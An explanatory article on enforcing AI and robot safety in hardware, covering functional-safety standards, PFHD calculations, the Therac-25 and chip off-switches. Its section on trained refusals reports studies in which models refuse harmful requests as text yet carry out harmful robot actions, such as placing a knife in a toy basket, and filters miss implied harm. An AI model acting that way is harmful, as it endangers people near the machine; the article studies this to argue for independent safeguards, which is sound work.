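# Requiring hardware-level safety enforcement in AI and robotic systems: standards, certification and law

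## What it means to enforce safety in hardware

Hardware-level safety enforcement limits what a machine or AI system can do by means of a physical device or dedicated circuit that the system's own software cannot change. Examples include an emergency stop that cuts power to a robot's motors and a circuit inside a processor that keeps the processor idle until a valid cryptographic permission arrives. The idea is far older than AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when needed. A sensor that switches off an electric motor before its windings overheat is part of functional safety, but better insulation on the windings is not, even though it also makes the motor safer. Engineers divide the work into safety functions, each with a trigger and a required result. For example, a robot arm must stop when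 a person crosses a light curtain. Engineers grade how dependable each function must be by a safety integrity level (SIL) or a performance level (PL).

General-purpose AI models now control robots, which has reopened the subject of enforcing safety in hardware. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out that such systems can hit, cut and maim people. They judge the existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient and call for mandatory testing and certification. Whether the law should also require some limits to be built into hardware depends on which limits hardware can enforce.

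A practical test is to suppose that the AI issues the worst command available to it, at the worst moment. If the limit still holds, something other than the AI is enforcing it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a number. It calls a barrier "policy-independent" if the barrier acts without relying on the learned policy, meaning the model that picks the robot's actions, and it defines

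coverage = (critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier) ÷ (all critical hazards).

A robot with ten critical hazards and barriers against six of them scores 0.6, and the safety argument for the other four still depends on the model. The paper's list of barriers includes safety-rated stops, mechanical limits and interlocks (devices that block one action until another condition is met). It also includes independently evaluated safety filters, which can be ordinary software, so the list covers more than hardware-level enforcement.

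### Trained refusals, software filters and stop requests

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses the term "intervention authority" for the power of a person or system to modify, reject or replace a robot's action. Three common safeguards lack this authority, at least in the sense that matters here, although they appear to have it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and in chat this works fairly well. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models, changing only the interface, from text to control of a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium power bank into water. The models refused 73% of the requests as text, but only 18 to 25% in simulation, depending on the type of control. On the physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they commanded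 the position of the grippers. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but none of its physical trials. Some of the drop occurred because models misidentified objects, such as mistaking a doll for a bag, and so did not recognize the danger. But in simulation the models mostly went ahead even when the prompt named the objects. The study is small, with one wording per task, but it is enough to show that a trained refusal is a tendency of the same model that produces the dangerous motion.

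A software filter checks a model's inputs or outputs from outside the model. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on a low-cost arm through a control program whose filters clamp motions that are too fast or out of bounds. Given harmful instructions, such as putting a knife into a toy basket, the model attempted all 15 trials and completed four. The filters don't block such actions, because the arm can move a knife to a toy basket slowly and within bounds. When Grover asked the same model before the first motion whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. This check is promising and easy to add, but Grover tested it only on recorded opening frames, not in a live loop, and it relies on the model it is supposed to restrain. Separate filters can also fail. In *What the Guard Misses, the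 Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that three text filters flagged at most 6% of robot instructions whose harmful purpose was only implied, while human readers recognised 82%.

These results support enforcing safety in hardware, but they also show what it cannot do. A torque limit would not have kept the can off the burner, and a hardware speed limit would have allowed the knife, just as Grover's software clamps did. Hardware can enforce a limit only if someone can state it in terms a device can measure, such as speed, force, position, current or the presence of a key. It therefore cannot prevent harm that depends on the meaning of an act.

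A human supervisor's red stop button may open the circuit that feeds the motors, or it may send a stop command to a program that controls them. The two are easy to confuse because they look identical on the front panel. The second kind works only if the program is running, reads the command and acts on it. Among other metrics, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes measuring the time from a stop command to a verified safe state, such as zero velocity. This would expose the difference, because a button that only sends a command has no upper bound on that time if the program has hung.

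### From the steel stop to the chip

The simplest hardware limit is a mechanical stop, such as a steel block at the end of a joint's range that prevents a robot arm from swinging further, whatever the controller commands. It needs no power or signal, but it is crude because it stays in the same place for every task and nobody can move it when a person walks in.

One layer up, the limit acts on electrical power. A fuse melts when the current is too high. A contactor is a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed, so when the control current stops, the switch opens and the motor loses power. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits Used in Variable Speed Drives* (2016), machine builders used to implement motor safety functions with relays and contactors mounted outside the drive (the electronics that feed the motor a controlled current).

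Many drives now have built-in safety functions. Safe torque off (STO) prevents the drive from producing torque, and safely limited speed (SLS) keeps the motor below a set speed. According to Schneider Electric's documentation, the product standard for these functions is IEC 61800-5-2. Building them into the drive makes factories more productive, but drives without them are still in use, and DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, publishes example circuits for both types. Cutting torque is not always safe. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) gives the example of a hoist, whose load can fall once the motor stops holding it, so the designer has to provide another safeguard.

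The safety controller sits above the drive and is a small computer separate from the one that runs the AI. It reads the light curtains, door switches and stop buttons and signals the drives when to stop. In the usual arrangement, as Nidec describes it, either of two channels can stop the machine, so a fault in one sensor or processor does not disable the protection. The safety controller can run software, but hardware-level enforcement requires that the AI have no way to change that software or its settings. A controller that accepts new speed limits over the network from the AI's own computer does not meet this requirement.

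On the chip, the corresponding device is a secure element, a protected circuit that holds cryptographic keys the rest of the system cannot read. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious design, with thousands of redundant and varied security blocks spread throughout an AI accelerator, the type of processor that trains and runs large models. The chip would send out fresh random numbers and work only after receiving an authorisation in reply. The design exists only on paper. New hardware typically takes years to reach production, according to the paper, and even longer to replace the chips already in use.

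Each step upward allows finer limits, but it also adds parts that can fail and people whose work someone else has to check. A safety controller, for example, can slow a robot arm when someone approaches and let it speed up again afterwards, which a steel block cannot do.

### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a manufacturer removing hardware limits is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals had eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

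The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, which it made by firing its electron beam at a target. X-ray treatment needed about a hundred times the beam current because a metal filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong place, a raw beam could reach the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the protection. The same program also handled the operator's command to turn the beam off.

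In March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and finished the form within seconds. The program took about eight seconds to set the magnets and checked for edits during only part of that time, so it missed the change. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and an underdose of 6 units out of 202. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same sequence gave a second patient at the clinic a fatal overdose. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A one-byte counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped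 its check of the turntable.

The Therac-20 had the same software error that killed people in Tyler, Texas, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only tripped fuses and breakers. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that this happened on his machine whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then not for months. After news of the Tyler accidents spread, he traced the blown fuses to the software error, which the students had triggered by editing forms in unusual orders.

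This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident history offers, and it supports the claim that an independent device can stop an error nobody has foreseen, because the device responds to the machine's physical state, whatever caused it. AECL's own safety assessments were unreliable. Its 1983 analysis left out residual software errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, though it could never show that the switch had failed. It changed the switch and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed. The US Food and Drug Administration eventually insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, and AECL also added a circuit that shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse.

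Leveson and Turner argue against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on any single cause. Alongside the removed hardware interlocks, they count weak incident reporting, careless software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so knowledge of AECL's development process is partial. An interlock must also act quickly enough. The one at Tyler cut the beam after 0.3 seconds, which was too late. A rule against running the full beam without the filter is easy to build into a circuit, unlike a rule about vitamins in a child's snack bowl, another of Grover's tasks. The Therac's program contained no machine learning, but it is relevant to AI because it was too intricate for its makers to test exhaustively, and a learned model is even harder to test. The shift from hardware to software safeguards that worried the accidents'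 investigators has continued. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years later, Leveson remarks that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Two families: machines and chips

Hardware enforcement has the same definition for robots and AI chips, but the two cases have little else in common. A robot or a press can physically harm people near it, and the owner usually wants the safeguard to work because those people are the owner's staff or customers. Some owners bypass guards to save time, but few use laboratory equipment and substantial funding to defeat them. With an AI chip, the danger comes from what someone computes with it, possibly far away, and the owner may be the party that the limit is meant to restrain.

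Engineers traditionally separate safety from security. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe safety as dealing with random faults and unintended interactions, and security as dealing with deliberate attack. They write that the distinction is becoming less clear in robots, where sending a false laser signal into a distance sensor is an attack that can also cause a collision. They also argue that robots with learned behaviour still need mechanical interlocks, with the newer protections added on top.

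Two channels protect well against random failure because independent faults rarely strike both at once, but an attacker will disable both on purpose. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore calls for thousands of blocks of differing design. For the same reason, outsiders could trust the result only after examining how the chip was designed and manufactured and who supplied its keys. The evidence machine builders collect, that a safeguard rarely fails by chance, does not show a chip regulator whether it can withstand an attack.

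### Law, standard, certificate and technical report

People use these four words loosely, which causes much confusion about what is compulsory. For example, a factory in the European Union might buy a robot arm.

A law binds the maker or the factory, and a public authority can enforce it. Laws tend to be general. ABB's guide for machine builders explains that national laws in the EU require machines to meet the essential health and safety requirements of the Machinery Directive. Requirements this general mean that a robot arm must be safe to use, but they leave most of the engineering open.

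A standard is a technical document that sets out engineering requirements agreed by experts in a standards body. The main one for robot arms is ISO 10218. A standard becomes binding only when a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has listed robot standards under a note that they "are NOT OSHA regulations" and serve as guidance. Perlo and colleagues favour industry-led standards for AI-driven robots partly because they can be ready before legislation is. Leveson and Turner cautioned that a company may feel it has met its duty by following the standard, and do nothing more.

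A certificate is a statement, usually from a testing organisation, that a particular product met a particular standard when someone examined it. A robot arm's certificate may cover its emergency stop and its speed limit. It does not cover a bladed gripper that the factory bolts on later, or a new version of the safety controller's software, unless it lists them.

A technical report gives information and advice but sets no requirements. OSHA lists one for the same arm, ISO/TR 20218-1, on the safe design of grippers and other tools at the end of a robot's arm. The international document on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469 of 2024, is also a technical report, so the arm's maker can follow its advice but can't certify the arm against it.

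## How the reliability of a safety function is specified and calculated

The specification of a safety function states what the function must do and how rarely it may fail to do it. The general method for both comes from IEC 61508, the standard for safety functions carried out by electrical and programmable systems. Machine builders can choose between two more specific standards. IEC 62061 is the machinery version of IEC 61508 and grades safety functions by SIL. ISO 13849-1 grew out of an older European standard, also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts, and grades by PL. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218 aligns its functional-safety requirements with both standards.

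The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 for the third edition of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). ISO 13849-1 is in its fourth edition, from 2023, and IEC last amended IEC 62061 in March 2026.

### From a hazard to a required level

Designers identify the hazard before they choose components. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a circular saw behind a door, where the hazard is that the blade keeps turning after the operator opens the door. Under ISO 12100, the standard for risk assessment, the builder should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. A saw needs a blade and someone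 has to clear out the shavings, so the builder adds a safety function that disconnects the motor when the door opens.

That sentence is still too vague to build from. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists the details that the standard now requires, including the trigger, the reaction, the longest permitted time between the two, how often the function will have to act, what happens if the power fails, which function takes priority in a conflict, and when the machine may restart. If one of these is wrong, a device can work perfectly and still protect nobody. If the response time is stated, for example, a reviewer can see on paper that an interlock is too slow, as the one on the Therac-25 in Tyler was.

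The next step is to determine the required performance level (PL). ISO 13849-1 derives it from the severity of the injury, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. Each factor has two possible values, and their combination gives a level from PL a to PL e. The saw can kill or maim, and the operator opens the door regularly, but the blade is easy to see and there is room to step back, so the required level is PL d. It would be PL e if there were no room to step back.

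IEC 62061 uses points instead. The builder scores exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the difficulty of avoiding harm, adds the scores, and looks up the total in a table against severity. Lundteigen gives the saw the highest severity and 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points, which leads to SIL 2, the counterpart of PL d. She treats escape as possible in the first method and as rarely possible in the second. The more favourable score for escape would lower the total to 8, which is still SIL 2. The scales are coarse enough to absorb such differences, but all later calculations are compared with a target that rests on judgement.

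Each level corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 shortens the abbreviation to PFH, with no technical change.

| PFHD (per hour) | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 (IEC 61508 only) |

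PL d therefore allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years. This is an average rate across many machines, not the expected life of a door switch. If 114 such saws ran around the clock, fewer than one a year, on average, would lose its door function. That failure can injure someone only if the door is opened. These ranges apply to functions that have to act more than once a year, as most machine safeguards do. For functions needed less often, IEC 61508 has a separate measure, the probability that the function fails when it is needed.

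### Four quantities behind the number

The category describes the structure of the safety function. In categories B and 1, a single channel runs from the sensor through the logic to the switch that cuts the power, so one fault can disable the function. Category 1 also requires components with a good record in safety applications. Category 2 keeps the single channel but adds automatic tests, which normally run at least a hundred times as often as the function has to act. Category 3 has two channels, so the function survives any single fault. Category 4 also has two, and the designer must ensure that undetected faults cannot accumulate until both channels fail. The category limits the performance level (PL) the function can reach, however good its components are. According to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), the highest level is PL b for category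 B, PL c for category 1 and PL d for category 2.

Mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) describes the parts in one channel. It counts only failures that disable the protection. A contactor that fails open merely stops the saw, but one whose contacts have welded together keeps the blade turning. For parts that wear out with use, the manufacturer states B10D, the number of cycles after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. The builder then calculates

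MTTFD = B10D ÷ (0.1 × cycles per year).

The contactor in Lundteigen's example has a B10D of two million cycles. If the operator opens the door once a day, its MTTFD is about 54,800 years. If the operator opens it every minute of a 16-hour day, the contactor switches 350,400 times a year and its MTTFD drops to 57 years. The door switch has an MTTFD ten times as long, 571 years. The failure rates of the components in a channel add up, so the channel's MTTFD is 1 ÷ (1/571 + 1/57), or about 52 years.

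Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself, calculated as the rate of detectable dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures (Nix, *Safety of Machinery*, 2023). Siemens' *Protective Door with Spring-loaded Interlocking with an S7-1500* (2021) shows how a system can detect such failures using an auxiliary contact on each contactor that signals whether the contactor opened. If a contactor has welded shut, the safety controller detects the fault at the next switching operation and prevents the machine from restarting until someone has fixed it.

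For the saw, Lundteigen assumes 60% coverage for the door switch and 75% for the contactor, which gives a weighted average of 73.6%. She calls this medium and accepts a category 2 design, but medium coverage starts at 90% in her own table. At 73.6% the design reaches only PL c, one level below what the saw requires.

Common-cause failures, in which a single event disables both channels, limit how much a second channel can help. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two ordinary controllers destroyed by the same overvoltage. ISO 13849-1 addresses these failures with a checklist that awards points for precautions, and a design needs at least 65 points to pass. Siemens, for example, fits its door with two position switches that work on different mechanical principles. IEC 62061 instead includes β, the fraction of failures that affect both channels together, in the calculation.

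All four quantities meet in the formula for a pair of identical devices, either of which can stop the machine:

PFHD ≈ ((1 − β) × λDU)² × T + β × λDU.

Here λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss, calculated as (1 − DC) ÷ MTTFD with MTTFD converted to hours. T is the interval between inspections or replacements. The first term covers two independent failures in the same interval, and the second covers failures from a common cause.

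Lundteigen uses this to correct the saw's design by adding a second contactor. Each contactor has a λDU of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, β is 10%, and her result implies a T of about a year. Independent failures then contribute 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and common causes 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, or about 97% of the contactors' total. The second contactor reduces the contactors' contribution roughly tenfold, far less than multiplying two small probabilities would suggest. The single door switch adds 8.0 × 10⁻⁸. Excluding the controller, the sum is 1.32 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the range for SIL 2.

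### An emergency stop under both standards

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a complete calculation for a real product, taken from a Siemens guide to an emergency stop with a fail-safe controller. The paper uses the calculation as a benchmark for a walking robot that cannot simply cut its power. In the Siemens example, someone presses the button (detection), the controller processes the signal (evaluation), and two contactors cut the power (reaction). The function fails if any of these three stages fails, so its PFHD is the sum of theirs.

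| Subsystem | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The evaluation figures match because the manufacturer supplies them ready-made: 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. IEC 62061 does not cover the design of complex programmable subsystems, so machine builders usually buy them already rated and add the supplied figures to their own.

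The contactors' PFHD is about five times higher under IEC 62061 than under ISO 13849-1, almost entirely because of β. The IEC calculation uses a conservative β of 10%. Under ISO 13849-1, a design that has passed the checklist takes its PFHD from a lookup table that assumes 2%. This fivefold difference in β closely matches the ratio of the two PFHD values, 7.30 to 1.45.

The stop button differs in the other direction, because ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD that a designer may claim. In category 4 the cap is 2,500 years per channel, which corresponds to a failure rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Two percent of that rate is 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly the figure in the table. The IEC calculation has no such cap, so it uses the full theoretical life of a button that people rarely press.

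The two totals come from applying different conventions to the same hardware, and neither is the true failure rate of the emergency stop. Here both lead to the same grade, PL e or SIL 3. The gap is much wider in Siemens's calculation for the lock that keeps a protective door shut until the machine has stopped. The lock's MTTFD is 45,662 years, but ISO 13849-1 caps it at 100 years because the design is category 2. The total is 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ under ISO 13849-1 and 4.25 × 10⁻⁹ under IEC 62061, a factor of 55. A regulator that wrote a PFHD limit into law would therefore also have to name the calculation method.

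### Why a low number does not earn a higher grade

The emergency stop's value of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ is in the range for SIL 4, but it isn't rated SIL 4 because the machinery standards go no higher than SIL 3 and PL e. Lundteigen suspects that they leave out SIL 4 because people interact with machines so much. At SIL 4, human error would have to introduce almost no dangerous faults.

Siemens rates the door lock only SIL 2, although its calculated value of 4.25 × 10⁻⁹ is better than SIL 3 requires. The lock has only one channel, and the calculation assumes that its bolt will never break. Engineers call such an assumption a fault exclusion, and IEC 62061 limits the SIL of a subsystem that depends on one. Similarly, ISO 13849-1 does not allow a subsystem to reach PL e on fault exclusions alone.

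With one contactor instead of two, the saw's PFHD would be 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the range for SIL 2. But only 85% of the contactor's failures are either harmless or detected, so IEC 62061 limits a single contactor to SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the builder must add the second contactor even though the calculated PFHD is already low enough. This requirement is sensible because failure rates come from tests and catalogues and may be wrong. If the real rate is ten times higher than the catalogue's, a second contactor still offers protection when the first fails.

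### Random and systematic failure

The calculations so far cover only random hardware failures, such as welded contacts, broken springs and burnt-out transistors. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but manufacturers can measure how often they occur. A systematic failure has a cause that remains until someone changes the design, manufacturing process, operating procedure or documentation. Examples are a wrong specification, a programming error, or a switch used in an environment too dusty for it. Such a fault is present in every copy of the product from the day it ships and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Hauke and colleagues write that if designers neglect the basics of avoiding such faults, even the best failure figures "are of no benefit". AECL's estimate for the Therac-25, for example, did not account for software errors like those that killed patients.

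Since nobody has a reliable way to calculate the rate of design errors, the standards prescribe how people must work. ISO 13849-1 now requires a functional safety plan to prevent mistakes in specification, implementation and later modification. Programmers must write a software specification, derive the design and the code from it, and test each stage against the document it came from. They must prevent the rest of the program from accessing safety-related variables. The measures become stricter as the required level rises. Some precautions are built into the machine itself, such as circuits that stop it when power is lost, or two channels that use different technologies.

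The last step is validation, in which someone checks by analysis and testing that the finished function meets its specification, including the category, the MTTFD and DC values, the common-cause precautions and the software. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, advises that this person be independent of the designer. The third edition of IEC 61508 sets more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those who assess their work. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved, meaning how far its development process justifies trust in it. A component with a very low PFHD can therefore still be unfit for a high SIL if its systematic capability is too low.

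This evidence of careful work is a weaker predictor of safety than a measured failure rate, because a team can follow every step and still overlook a hazard. But it directs attention to errors that redundancy cannot remove and that would otherwise be left out.

The method is hard to extend to AI because a trained model's mistakes are systematic. Suppose a vision model fails to recognise a person kneeling behind a pallet. No part has broken, and every copy of the model will make the same mistake with the same image. An engineer could run the model on two certified processors with a combined PFHD of 10⁻⁹, and that figure would be correct, but it would not account for this mistake. Two copies of one model fail together, so β for this kind of failure is close to 100%.

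The rate at which a model misses people is hard to use as a failure rate, because the usual calculations assume that failure rates are constant. A model's miss rate varies with the lighting, the clothing and the layout of the site, so a figure from one factory may be badly wrong in another. In a draft technical report on calculating PFHD, ISO leaves it to users to verify that the assumption holds for their system. Following a prescribed development process is not an easy substitute, because reviewers must be able to trace a requirement through the design into the code, and nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI.

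The calculation still works when the AI is outside the safety function and a separate chain of button, controller and contactors stops the machine. But the AI can still affect the result by changing how often those components cycle. In Lundteigen's example, opening the door every minute instead of once a day reduced the channel's MTTFD from about 49,800 years to 52. A learned controller that repeatedly drives an arm into its limits, triggering the safety function each time, would wear out the contactors in the same way. The builder therefore has to base the expected number of stops on the AI's observed behavior and recheck it whenever the model changes.

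## Whether AI may be part of a safety function

The main document on how AI relates to safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards published unchanged under the same title in 2024. TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. Developers can put AI inside the safety function, for example to recognise people and stop a machine to protect them. They can also let AI run the machine and build a conventional safety function around it. A learned controller used this way is outside the safety function, but it still wears out the contactors if it keeps triggering safety stops. Finally, developers can use AI to help design safety functions, for example by writing code or test cases.

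Hardware-level enforcement normally means building a conventional safety function around the AI. The pressure to use AI within the safety function itself comes from hazards that conventional sensors recognise poorly, such as a person among pallets.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 divides the three uses into six usage levels.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A model decides when to brake |
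| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs that a sensor is failing |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A model generates the braking logic |
| B2 | Helps develop a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A model helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A motion controller changes how often the safety function has to act |
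| D | Stays outside and cannot affect the safety function | A planning model runs in a sealed-off environment |

The technology class describes how far functional-safety methods can handle the AI technique. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing standards. An example is a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand. In class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. In class III, neither existing standards nor any known extra methods are enough. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, while the network itself is more likely class II or III.

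Level and class together determine what the developer has to do. Existing standards are enough for class I at every level. They are also enough for any class at level D, because the AI cannot affect the safety function there. Level D is the only level at which a model may keep learning in service. TR 5469 offers no way to use class III AI at any other level. For class II, it calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" in the same words at all five levels from A1 to C. A developer therefore has to work out how much more to do for a model that decides when to brake than for one that only affects how often the brakes act.

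The suggested method divides the AI system into three stages: collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. For each stage, developers list the properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the results. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, gives examples of criteria that count errors per pixel, image, sequence or data set. The choice of unit matters because a detector that misses a person in one video frame and finds them in the next may be safe enough, but one that misses them for a whole sequence is not.

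In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the research institute of the German accident insurers, criticised the draft scheme because its usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole machine is. They also objected that the classes depend only on compliance with standards and not on any feature of the technology, although the report containing the scheme exists because the standards do not cover AI. The published version still defines the classes this way, so an unchanged network can move from class III to class II when someone develops an adequate method. The classes still help an assessor determine whether any route to approval exists. But the outcome for a neural network depends on whether it falls in class II or class III, and competent assessors can disagree about whether a method is adequate.

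A machine can also reach level D without hardware-level enforcement. TR 5469 gives a sandbox or a hypervisor (a program that keeps other programs apart on one computer) as an example of sufficient separation, and both can be software. The machine's safety then depends on the AI being unable to break out of that software.

### What the third edition of IEC 61508 adds

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets the 2010 edition as recommending against AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI makes it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable and testable. However, the entry behind this interpretation is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and fault correction is only one possible use of AI.

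The third edition, which IEC had not published by early December 2026, introduces the technology classes. Its draft parts differ on which classes the standard covers. In IEC's draft of Part 1, on general requirements, the standard applies to class I and, together with the additional requirements of the new ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, to class II. The draft does not list class III as covered. IEC's 2025 voting draft of Part 3, on software, groups classes II and III and applies to both. Its notes refer to TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series for details.

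The Part 3 wording is poor grounds for claiming that class III software is permitted in a safety function, because Part 3 is meant for use with Part 1, and because class III consists of techniques for which nobody knows adequate methods. The mismatch between the two parts may be an editing error, since the drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. Until the final text is out, it is safer to assume that the narrower scope in Part 1 governs.

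Neither wording explains how to make a neural network safe. According to its foreword, the draft of Part 3 limits its AI requirements to references to outside guidance, and IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1 describes the change as a clarification of scope. The technical content therefore has to come from TS 22440.

That series deals with the same three uses as TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part sets requirements for use alongside functional-safety standards. Another part gives worked examples and, according to the British standards body BSI, also considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Requirements would be an advance on TR 5469, but it is uncertain whether they will be good enough for neural networks. The abstract of a talk hosted by exida, a functional-safety company, reports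 that the work is taking longer than expected and raises the question of whether crucial methods "are still to be discovered".

A note in the draft of Part 1 could mislead buyers. It allows hardware to have a SIL when running software of any class, including class III, but that SIL does not cover the model's errors.

### How the car industry handles it

Carmakers have less freedom to keep AI out of safety functions because they cannot fence off a public road. ISO's document for them is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It builds on two older standards, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains what each of the three covers. ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic errors in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough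 for the situation, such as when a vision model overlooks someone kneeling behind a pallet. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system itself.

Developers start from the car's safety requirements and assign some of them to the AI system. They then turn these into requirements specific to AI, using a definition of the inputs the system will meet, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) works through the example of a module that detects whether an automated car is still inside its permitted area. If the AI cannot meet a requirement, the developers must change the safety concept of the surrounding system.

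ISO/PAS 8800 treats training data almost as a separate component, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification and maintenance. It also covers the time after sale, including collecting field data and re-approving retrained models. All this evidence goes into an assurance argument (also called a safety case), which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

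This approach gives developers a way to use a neural network in a braking function, a matter the draft of IEC 61508 leaves to another document. But it produces an argument that someone has to judge, and numerical targets are only one part of that argument. A forklift maker could use the method, but the specification is for road vehicles, so following it would not show conformity with the machinery standards.

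### What testing can show

For ordinary software, the IEC's draft of Part 3 lets a maker claim a safety function's target failure rate by meeting all the standard's requirements. A neural network cannot meet all of them, so its developers may want to prove its reliability by running it long enough without a failure.

The time needed is easy to calculate. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

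T ≥ −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

For SIL 3, λ must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing this by testing takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or some 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. One failure during the test raises the total to about 5,400 years. A thousand machines running continuously could finish the failure-free test in 3.4 years, but all of them would need the same version of the model. The test must start again after retraining, because data added to fix one weakness can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. According to TR 5469, developers usually cannot test the effect of such data separately for each risk.

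Lower grades are feasible to test. The limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which takes 300,000 hours of operation to demonstrate. A hundred machines could complete that in about four months, though the result alone would not earn SIL 1.

A manufacturer does not have to test a brake circuit for 3,400 years, because contactors wear out with use and the manufacturer can run many of them quickly on a test bench. AI developers have no comparable way to speed up encounters with unfamiliar people in unfamiliar poses. They can generate millions of scenes in simulation, but then they have to show that the simulated scenes resemble real ones closely enough.

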